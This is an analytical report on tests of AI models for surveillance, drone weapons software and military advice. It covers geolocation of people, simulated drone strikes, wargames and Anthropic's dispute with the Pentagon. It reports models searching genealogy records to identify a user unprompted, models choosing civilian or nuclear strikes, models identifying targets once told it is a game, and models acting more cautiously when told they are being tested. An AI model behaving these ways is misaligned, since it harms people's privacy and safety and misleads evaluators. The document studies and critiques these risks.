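A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which an analyst would need two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished one in about 11 minutes. Anthropic reports no scores for human analysts, so the comparison covers speed, not accuracy. The posts were repetitive and unnatural, and the company treats the results as a ranking of the models, not as a measure of how they would perform on real accounts.

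### Locating people from photographs and posts

For the second test, Anthropic took 6,000 photographs from a public collection of Flickr images with known locations. It removed images that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups, and hid the location data. The models had to identify where each photo was taken without web search or other tools.

Anthropic had no human scores for these photographs, so it used scores from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of a Street View scene. The scores come from *PIGEON* (2023), which reports how players of different ranks performed over 458 matches.

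| Model or group of players | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division (top 0.01%) | 151 km | Not given |
| GeoGuessr Master Division | 174 km | Not given |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr Gold Division | 1,714 km | Not given |

Anthropic concludes that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities" at identifying where outdoor photos were taken. This is plausible, but the models and the GeoGuessr players they were compared with looked at different pictures. The players could turn and move around the scene, which gave them more information than a single photo. But their rounds got harder as a match went on, which raised their errors. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

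A specialist program, the main subject of *PIGEON*, already beat Champion Division players at this task in 2023. A sister program, built for ordinary photographs, had median errors of 383 km and 333 km on two sets of Flickr images from the same collection that Anthropic used. Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 do about as well as that program, and the Mythos models do far better, although Anthropic's filtering probably made its set easier. The main change is that a general-purpose model can now do this without special training, so anyone with access to the model can use this ability.

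General-purpose models have improved quickly at geolocating images. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025), the best model, OpenAI's o1, named the right country for 85% of images but the right city for only 14%. Anthropic attributes the Mythos models' lead to better vision and more knowledge of the world. Mythos 5 correctly placed one pub, the Stag's Head, in Cape Town. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 mistook it for a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand, and guessed Wellington and Melbourne.

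For someone trying to find a person, the rate within 1 km (the last column of the table) probably matters more than the median error. Errors of 37 km and 385 km are both too large to find a house. Kimi K3's rate within 1 km is about 70% of Mythos Preview's, so the open-weight model is much closer to the frontier by this measure than by median error.

The third test used GeoText, a collection of public tweets from 2010 with their locations attached. Anthropic selected 1,697 users who had a clear home area, gave the models one week of each user's posts and asked where the user lived. This time the models could search the web, though a monitor blocked any search that quoted a post or used a pseudonym from the collection.

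The results were close together. Mythos Preview had a median error of 20.1 km, Mythos 5 had 20.9 km, Opus 5 had 21.7 km, Kimi K3 had 26.4 km, and Sonnet 5 and the open-weight GLM 5.2 both had about 31 km. Always guessing New York City, where many of the users lived, gives an error of 727 km.

At least one model reliably placed 135 users, or 8%, within 1 km of home. Anthropic found that 95 of them had named a street, a student residence or a local venue. Another 17 had revealed their location less directly, through slang, sports teams and local television. Anthropic attributes the other 23 mostly to luck, because the model had named the centre of a city and the user happened to live nearby.

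A model might have seen these old tweets in training and remembered the answers. Anthropic tested this by giving the models only the pseudonyms of 185 users, and no model did better than the New York guess, so memory is an unlikely explanation. The age of the tweets is a bigger concern, since people may now be more careful about what they post, or may post far more in pictures and video.

Anthropic also noticed that the models often tried to identify users without being asked. When one user mourned a grandmother and gave her surname, both Mythos models searched genealogy records. They found the right metropolitan area but missed the user's home by about 90 km.

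All three tests resemble surveilling people in cities more than searching for a target on a battlefield. Anthropic acknowledges this and leaves battlefield targeting to future research.

### Drone strikes, payload drops and jammed GPS

In the weapons tests, a model writes flight software for a small simulated drone. It runs a test flight, reviews the result, edits the code and tries again until it has used all the flights it is allowed. A human engineer would work in roughly the same way, except that here all the flights are simulated.

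In the strike test, the software had 90 seconds to fly a kamikaze drone into a vehicle on a road, starting 300 to 450 metres away. In the scenario, an operator had already chosen the vehicle, so this was a test of guidance and not of an autonomous weapon. Anthropic measured the share of launches that hit across nine settings, which ranged from a parked, brightly coloured car to vehicles that were camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys.

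| Model | Parked, bright car | Car at road speed | All nine settings (540 launches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

When the car was painted a dull colour that blended into its surroundings, Opus 5 hit it on 8% of launches and no other model hit it at all. None of the models reliably succeeded in the settings with camouflage, evasion or decoys.

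The overall figures depend heavily on which settings Anthropic chose. Opus 5's 20% comes to about 108 hits, 48 of them on the parked, bright car. Nearly all of Kimi K3's hits were on that car too. With more easy settings, every model would have scored higher, so 20% is not an estimate of how often such a drone would hit something in a war.

**Payload drops.** In the second test, the drone takes off, finds a target and drops three weights on it. A flight succeeds if the weights' median distance from the target is five metres or less, which Anthropic says is roughly the lethal radius of a grenade.

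| Model | Still target | Target moving at 3 m/s | Camouflaged, zigzagging car | Weaving target in gusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Nearly 100% | 76% | 44% | 28% |
| Mythos 5 | Nearly 100% | 69% | 30% | 7% |
| Mythos Preview | 92% | 77% | 53% | 4% |
| Sonnet 5 | 92% | Under half | Almost none | Almost none |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 53% | Almost none | Almost none |

The payload test was much easier than the strike test, and even the weaker models could hit a still target. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, also hit a slowly moving target more often than not, so it may be of some use for attack drones despite its poor strike results.

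**Flight without reliable GPS.** Armies defend against drones by jamming, which blocks the satellite signal, and by spoofing, which replaces it with a false one. The model develops its software on twelve flights, and Anthropic then scores the software on five new ones. With a clean signal, every model except Sonnet 5 usually brought the drone to within a metre or two of its destination. When the signal disappeared, Opus 5 got about a third of its flights within five metres, while Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 ended up more than 100 metres away. Every model did badly against a subtle false signal, and none succeeded on the hardest route.

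Anthropic writes that its three strongest models can produce working software "for every simulated task we set". This is true of each of the three tests at its easier settings, but not at all settings, as the results for camouflage and spoofing show.

### Why 60 launches are less than they seem

Each strike setting has 60 launches per model, but these provide less evidence than 60 independent launches would. They come from five separate trials of twelve, and within a trial the model keeps editing the same program, so a bad start may worsen the results of all twelve launches.

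Opus 5 scored 80% on the parked car, with 48 hits out of 60. It could have reached that score by hitting nine or ten times in each of the five trials, or by hitting all twelve times in four trials and never in the fifth. In the second case, the model would have failed completely in one trial out of five, and with so few trials the true failure rate could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's published figures don't give the results trial by trial, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

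Survey researchers have a standard correction for this problem, the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, sets out. For groups of twelve launches, it is:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (12 − 1)

Here ρ (rho) is how closely the results within a trial resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Dividing 60 by the design effect gives the number of independent launches that would provide the same information. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 6.5, so the 60 launches carry about as much information as nine independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that when ρ is 1, each group of results counts as a single observation.

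The last column below gives the range of true hit rates that would fit an observed 80%, at the usual 95% level of confidence.

| Similarity within a trial (ρ) | Independent launches | Plausible true hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 68% to 88% |
| 0.2 | About 19 | 58% to 92% |
| 0.5 | About 9 | 48% to 95% |
| 1 | 5 | 38% to 96% |

The real value of ρ is probably somewhere in the middle, between 0 and 1, because the launches share a program but the program changes between launches. These ranges are also approximate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the most common kind of error bar is usually too narrow in small tests, and that correcting it for groups does not fix this when there is little data. The table uses the Wilson interval, which they recommend for small samples but tested on independent questions, not grouped ones.

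Some of Anthropic's comparisons hold up better than others after this correction. Each model has 45 trials across the nine settings. Even if each trial counts as one observation, Opus 5's plausible range is about 11% to 34% and Kimi K3's is about 0% to 11%, so Opus 5 is very likely better. Mythos Preview's range is about 6% to 26%, which overlaps heavily with Opus 5's, so the order of those two is much less certain. All the models flew the same randomised scenarios, so none scored better by getting an easier set.

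As with the nuclear classifier's false alarms, a score of zero in a small test does not prove the true rate is zero. Sonnet 5 never hit the moving car in 60 launches across five trials. If the launches were independent, its true hit rate could be as high as 6%, and if each trial counts as only one observation, it could be above 40%. The true rate is probably near the low end of that range, given how badly Sonnet 5 did on the parked car. But a developer that wanted to rule out a dangerous ability would need many more than five trials.

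### Whether the scores are a floor

Anthropic says its weapons results are "better interpreted as a floor rather than a ceiling". The models worked alone, without internet access or ready-made solutions to build on, and had a fixed number of flights. A real engineer would not face these limits and could also spot mistakes that the model missed. Anthropic thinks a human partner could have fixed many of the weaker models' errors.

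This is convincing as a claim about software, and the strike test's scoring strengthens it, because Anthropic counts every launch, including early ones made while the model is still finding its mistakes. A model that got its program working on the seventh launch and never missed again would score 50%. Someone building a weapon would keep only the final version of the program, which would probably hit more often than the model's score suggests.

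It is less convincing as a claim about weapons. The simulated landscape is much simpler than a real one, so software that works there may fail outdoors. Anthropic notes that the simulation is harder than reality in other ways. Camouflage works better in it, and some real drones have better cameras or dedicated equipment for following a target. Nobody knows whether the simulation is easier or harder than reality overall, because the study includes no flights with real hardware, which Anthropic says nothing can replace.

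*AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) offers an informal check on the hardware side. Matt Smith, a reporter with few technical skills, tried to build an autonomous drone on the advice of four chatbots, with chalk in place of a weapon. The software for recognising and tracking an object took one day, but the drone itself took months and the help of several hired experts, and it crashed repeatedly. In late July 2026 it finally flew a route by itself and returned to within a few feet of its starting point, but it smashed into the ground because the software had not handled altitude properly.

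Smith's experience fits the pattern in the biology trials, in which AI helped novices far more at a computer than in a laboratory. It suggests that a good score in Anthropic's simulator is not a lower bound on what a beginner can achieve when they also have to build the aircraft. But it is only one person's experience, and it is weak evidence about people who already have the hardware. Anthropic's claim is much stronger for groups like the Yemen cell and the Russian freelancers, which mainly wanted software from Claude.

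The scores also don't account for safeguards. They measure what the models can do, but a customer who asked Claude for this software would now have to get past Anthropic's new classifiers. Kimi K3 has no such protection once someone runs it on their own computer.

None of this measures uplift, which would require a trial with people. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) was such a trial, but used a robot dog instead of a drone. Eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, formed two teams and tried to program the robot to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed more tasks and took about half as long. The comparison is direct but very small. As with the drone launches, the same chance events affect everyone on a team, so the eight participants amount to little more than one observation per team.

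Before that experiment, Anthropic found that the model used in it, Opus 4.1, couldn't do the tasks alone. It got stuck on connecting to the robot, as the team without Claude did. Opus 4.1 still doubled the speed of the team that used it, so failing a solo test doesn't prove that a model gives no help. Less than a year later, Anthropic repeated the tasks with Claude working largely by itself.

### Other tests of models and drones

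Anthropic's September study is weak evidence about progress over time because it compares models from a single year. The older Mythos Preview did slightly better than Mythos 5 on most of the tests. Drone-Bench, a benchmark from the start-up Andon Labs, covers a longer period.

Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* reports results for 15 models, from GPT-4o to the models of mid-2026. The overall job is to fly a drone through an office, find a particular person and follow them. Andon Labs divided it into five tasks: building a map from video, locating the drone on the map, flying between rooms, recognising the person and following them. Andon Labs staff solved each task with the help of coding agents, and a model passes if it does at least as well as they did. Andon Labs ran the tests itself and did not give Anthropic access to the benchmark.

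The best model, Claude Fable 5, passed four of the five tasks on its best run but only three on average. Models' typical performance was about six months behind their best. This gap matters for weapons because an army needs equipment that works nearly every time, while a criminal who needs only one success can keep trying.

Andon Labs also put Fable 5's software on a real drone. It followed a person more closely than the human team's software did, but its map was poor, and it flew the drone into a wall it had identified as a doorway. Anthropic and Andon Labs predicted that the whole job would suddenly become feasible once a model could make a good map. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had beaten the human team's results on all five tasks, according to *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026). The prediction therefore held up well, at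 least for the separate tasks. However, the benchmark involves only slow drones, few people and one office.

Josh Holder, an aerospace engineer, built a different benchmark with almost the same name, DroneBench, in early 2026. Its four tasks come from ordinary drone engineering, such as estimating a drone's position from patchy sensor data. Success rates rose from about 20% to 60% in three months, and Claude Opus 4.6 had some success on every task. Most of the tasks took Holder an hour or two, so they are easier than building a complete system.

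Holder finds these results "chilling" but doubts that the main danger is AI helping amateurs. He argues that one drone can do only limited harm, unlike a virus, and that a determined person could have written this kind of software in 2022. He worries more about AI systems that could themselves modify and control drones. His point about 2022 is a fair challenge to Anthropic's claim that the expertise is scarce, but it applies better to the basic flying in his benchmark than to hitting a moving car, which most of Anthropic's models could rarely do.

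Academic and industrial researchers have flown real drones with language models. In *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025), an AI model wrote every line of code for a drone control station, which the researchers used with a drone in flight. They found that development was far faster than in earlier projects where people wrote the code. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) connects models to drones through simple commands such as "take off". The researchers tested 22 models, most of them in simulation, and six of the models flew real quadcopters.

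In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), researchers at the South Korean company NAVER Cloud tested ten models that steered a drone by choosing each movement as it flew. The frontier models succeeded most often but responded so slowly that they lost moving targets. The researchers then trained a very small model for the task, which raised its success rate in simulation from 0% to 31%. It also beat the frontier models in real flight.

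Two of their findings bear on Anthropic's study. Results on real drones broadly followed those in simulation, which gives some support to using a simulator to rank models, although delays and hardware limits mattered more on real drones. The small model's success also suggests that the most dangerous use of a frontier model may be to write software or train a smaller model that then flies the drone, and the frontier model's developer could stop that help only before takeoff.

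OpenAI, Google DeepMind and government testing institutes do not appear to have published a comparable test of weapons software, though they may have run such tests privately. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) is the nearest independent work, but it mainly examines whether models agree to pick out targets and does not measure how accurately they do it. Anthropic's strike, payload and GPS figures therefore have no published outside replication.

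### What Anthropic concludes about chips and China

Anthropic concludes from the study that developers of closed models should add safeguards, researchers should find better ways to make open-weight models safe, and democracies should check that their surveillance laws still work when a government no longer needs many analysts. It also calls for protecting democracies' lead in computer chips and chipmaking machines, which it says would slow AI development by authoritarian states. It quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning about a model "trained in secret and handed only to the People's Liberation Army".

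The tests support the conclusion that safeguards on Claude alone won't solve the problem, since they show that a freely available model can locate people and hit simple targets. They provide little evidence about chips, because Anthropic did not measure how a model's scores depend on the computing power behind it and could not test a secret Chinese military model. Chip controls might slow the development of the next Kimi model, but they can't take back the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have, and they would do little about state drone programmes that need no frontier model.

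Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this advice. Moonshot is a competitor, and a shortage of chips in China would hold it back. Tighter rules for open-weight models would help any company that sells access to closed ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that, on the day the study came out, Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, of copying its models. If the accusation is true, part of Kimi K3's ability may come from Claude, and preventing copying could matter as much as restricting chips.

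Anthropic's interest in presenting the danger as mainly Chinese is a reason to want outside tests, but it is not evidence that the scores are wrong. Its own models were the most capable in all six tests, which works against that interest. On these figures, someone who wanted drone software in September 2026 would have done best with Claude, if they could get past its safeguards.

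## Outside tests of how models choose targets

Anthropic's tests measured how well models find people and steer drones, but not what a model recommends when a commander asks what to attack. A model that is very good at locating buildings could still advise bombing a hospital. Armed forces already use commercial models in decision-support systems. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude during Operation Epic Fury through Maven Smart System, a platform made by the contractor Palantir.

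Most published tests of models' advice on targets come from universities and think tanks. The researchers place models in fictional wars and tally the actions the models choose.

### Distinction and proportionality

These counts are based on two rules from the law of war. The rule of distinction allows armed forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The second rule defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage.

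Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

The law has no separate category for objects often called dual-use, such as a power station that supplies both a radar base and a city. The station is a civilian object unless it meets the conditions for a military objective. If it does, the attacker must still weigh the harm to the city and take feasible precautions to reduce it.

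### Ninety simulated air wars

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six invented countries in an air conflict. On each of 14 turns, every country could take three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen were messages, cyber operations and other steps short of a strike. The other 15 were strikes, with five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power facilities, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

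Each model played 30 simulations, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. The scenario was otherwise the same.

Drinkall counted the civilian and dual-use strikes in each simulation. To measure their severity, Drinkall also assigned each type of strike an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three real attacks. These numbers range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. A model that attacked a bridge (5), a railway station (30) and a hospital (210) would have one civilian strike, two dual-use strikes and an average harm of about 82 expected civilian deaths per strike.

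| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 20 of 30 | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 5 of 30 | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Even Llama chose a civilian target only about once in 70 actions, given that six countries each took three actions on each of 14 turns, or 252 actions in total. But none of these strikes had an obvious military purpose, and a headquarters could hardly accept an adviser that proposed bombing a refugee camp even that rarely.

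Llama attacked civilian targets in significantly more simulations than the other two models. Only Llama and Gemini differed significantly in the number of civilian strikes. Region made little difference to civilian strikes. Average harm rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test that stopped after a few turns would have missed the most harmful turns.

The civilian count fits the rule of distinction fairly well. The harm score covers only half of proportionality, because it includes expected deaths but not military advantage, so it can't show whether a particular strike on a power station was excessive. Drinkall treats the score as a way to compare models and points out that only people can break the law of war. A civilian strike in the simulation is advice that a commander probably couldn't lawfully follow.

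Drinkall acknowledges that offering the models so many strikes may have made them more aggressive. The study also had no human players for comparison. Because the list labelled every target, the study did not test whether models would mistake a clinic for a barracks, which is probably a more common danger in a real war.

### Knowing the rules and following them

GPT-4o tied for first place among 21 models on a written test of the same law. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested the models with 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US military rules on the law of war, the use of force and professional ethics. Average scores ranged from 81% to 95%. Yet GPT-4o attacked civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. The two tests differ too much for a strict comparison, but a high score on the rules is weak evidence of how a model will act in a long crisis.

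A test of newer models comes closer to real planning. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models for plans in 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The scenarios included human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of the situations where it applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in 31% to 38.5%. When the researchers compressed one of these to save memory, its compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%. The small models' low compliance is a serious problem for an army that wants AI at the front, where it can't count on a connection to a data centre.

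Three AI models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, judged the plans against checklists written by military lawyers. The exact ranking at the top may be unreliable because all three were also contestants, and they finished first, second and fourth. But the gap between large and small models is too wide for favouritism to explain.

Li and colleagues also found that how often a model refused was a poor guide to how well its plans complied with the law. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1%, but Claude's plans broke the law less often. The closed models all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused similar scenarios set in the former Soviet Union.

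### Escalation, and how easily a prompt changes it

Other researchers study whether models make a crisis worse. In a 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues, five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all tended to escalate suddenly, sometimes to nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, but later researchers, including Drinkall, have reused the design.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, used this simulation to test whether ordinary users could reduce escalation. They had a small open-weight model, Mistral-7B, play eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. The researchers changed either the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, or the wording of its instructions, and ran each version ten times.

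| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Told to think about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Told to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding the de-escalation instruction, which was fewer than 50 words, to a prompt of about 1,800 words eliminated nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

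The results support the narrower conclusion that a user who wants restraint can get more of it from this model. The researchers did not measure whether the countries still achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every threat would have scored well. And if 50 words of instructions can make a model much more restrained, other instructions might make it more aggressive, in which case its behavior depends heavily on who writes them.

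Larger models still escalated in the wargames of 2026. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a minor one to surrender.

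Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. The models in Payne's study had to reflect on the situation before every move, but they still escalated. The subject a model has to reflect on probably matters more than whether it reflects, which would fit the difference between Elbaum and Panter's two instructions.

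A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to many variations of 151 expert-written scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. The share of answers that chose either to use or to threaten to use them ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model.

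Part of the gap arises because Payne counts games in which a model used nuclear weapons at least once, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. A 2% chance at each of 20 independent decisions gives a one-in-three chance of at least one use. Payne's models also played to win over many turns, against opponents who had already threatened or deceived them. A headquarters that consulted a model every day of a war would be closer to Payne's situation, even if each answer looked safe by itself.

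Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be the opposite. A lower temperature might make the answers more consistent, but the researchers did not test that, and a consistent model can still give bad advice. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

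### Why a fielded system may behave differently

Small changes to a test can greatly change its results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had models advise a country that was already winning and could destroy a defenceless opponent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. GPT-5.2 almost always recommended it in both languages.

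Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly. Similarly, Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports that about half of the commercial models Vals AI's researchers tested identified targets when simply asked, and almost all did so when told it was for a game. Some of the aggression in these studies may come from models treating the task as a game in which nobody dies.

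A different framing has the opposite effect. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that this was a test of their alignment with human values, and every model's score went down. The chance of success had the largest influence on the scores of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest influence on the scores of 12 models with it. An obvious safety test could make a model look more cautious than it would be in a military headquarters.

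The models in military use may also differ from the public ones. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon has begun deploying "military-tuned" frontier models. A system like Maven also gives the model the contractor's instructions and the armed forces' data, and staff can reject its advice. These differences could make the system safer than the public model, or less safe if the tuning removes refusals that would have stopped bad advice.

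The researchers mostly concede that their results may not carry over to military systems. Drinkall does not claim to predict how military versions will behave, but chose models from companies with US defence contracts and thinks it plausible that their biases would survive retraining. That assumption is reasonable for a lightly adapted model, though Elbaum and Panter's results suggest that even light changes can matter. Jensen and colleagues say that any model used with its own instructions, documents and tools needs a separate, independent evaluation. The studies are more useful for identifying failures to test for in such an evaluation than for estimating how often a fielded system would fail.

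### Who should test the advice

None of the seven large developers' safety frameworks sets a threshold for how a model chooses targets or handles a military crisis, so none requires tests of these behaviours before release. It is not publicly known whether any developer runs such tests anyway, before release or before supplying a model to an armed force. The need for them is growing, because in August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to an AI portal that already offered Gemini (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

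*Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a presentation by the Pentagon's AI office, distinguishes tests of a model by itself, tests of the model inside a larger system, and tests of the finished product on realistic missions against realistic adversaries. The academic studies cover only the model by itself. The developer is best placed to repeat and extend that work because it knows how it trained the model. The contractor can test the whole system, including the instructions it has written. Only the armed forces can supply realistic missions, secret data and the officers who will use the advice.

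Final responsibility should rest with the armed forces, because their commanders approve the attacks and the law of war applies to them. But they can't meet that responsibility well if the developer and the contractor withhold what they know. Each of the three could also assume that another has checked for the worst failures, and tuning makes this more likely. A developer may count a refusal to discuss an attack as a safeguard, while Johns and colleagues count any refusal in their military test as a failure. If a contractor trains the refusals away, the developer's earlier safety results no longer apply to the model, and someone has to test it again.

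DefenseScoop (2024) reported that in February 2024 the Pentagon gave Scale AI, which later built FORTRESS, a one-year contract to develop ways of testing language models for military planning. Scale AI also sells Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 adapted for such planning, so it has a commercial interest in what the tests require. Its researchers worked with Jensen on the nuclear benchmark, but Defense Llama was not among the eight models tested. A year after the contract, a presentation of the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* still listed "immature" testing practices among the limitations.

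Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) write in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that no binding standards govern how countries design, validate or deploy military AI. The law of war does require many states to review new weapons before using them, but software that only gives advice may not count as a weapon. Drinkall also notes that advance review is poorly suited to systems whose behaviour changes with later updates.

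Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that in October 2026 a bipartisan group of US senators proposed new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance on testing. Reporting could show the Pentagon which tests a contractor had skipped. But if the guidance stays voluntary, the armed forces would still have to write the tests they want into each contract.

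## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and what defence contracts do to assessment

In 2025 four developers of frontier models signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. OpenAI signed in June, and Anthropic, Google and xAI signed in July. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether the Pentagon could use Claude for anything the law allows. By March 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and Anthropic had sued. One court has since ruled for Anthropic and another for the Pentagon.

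### How the developers came to work for the military

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recalls that Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to help find targets, in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir took over Google's share of the work. Google then promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms.

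The large developers later loosened their rules. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it still forbade using its models to develop weapons. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies and their contractors, as an exception to its ban on military use. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons and surveillance.

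Anthropic was also a willing supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which went in the company's favour, describes its early work for the government. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 they got their own version, Claude Gov. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. By January 2026 the company's rules for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, as they always had.

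Anthropic could not enforce these two limits by technical means. It cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and it cannot alter or switch off a model it has delivered. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the system cannot block anything. The limits were contractual promises, and Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only if someone told it.

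### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services must permit "any lawful use".

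Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The district court later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

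Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed in early March.

The government's lawyers described the ban on contractors much more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary of the case, they told the district court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They also said that, under this designation, contractors could even use it as a tool for writing software that would go into a national security system.

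### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's best argument is that the elected government should set military policy, not a supplier. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor Congress chose Amodei. A supplier that can add its own limits to those in the law makes part of the country's military policy. Toh and Mullins report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that no single company should control the military's rules and policies. The appeals court largely agreed. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as writing that the President and the Secretary of War "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

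There is also a practical argument that an officer who relies on a model in combat needs to know it will work, and would not want to depend on calling the developer for permission. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits at a meeting in December 2025, but that the Pentagon would have had to phone the company for permission in real time.

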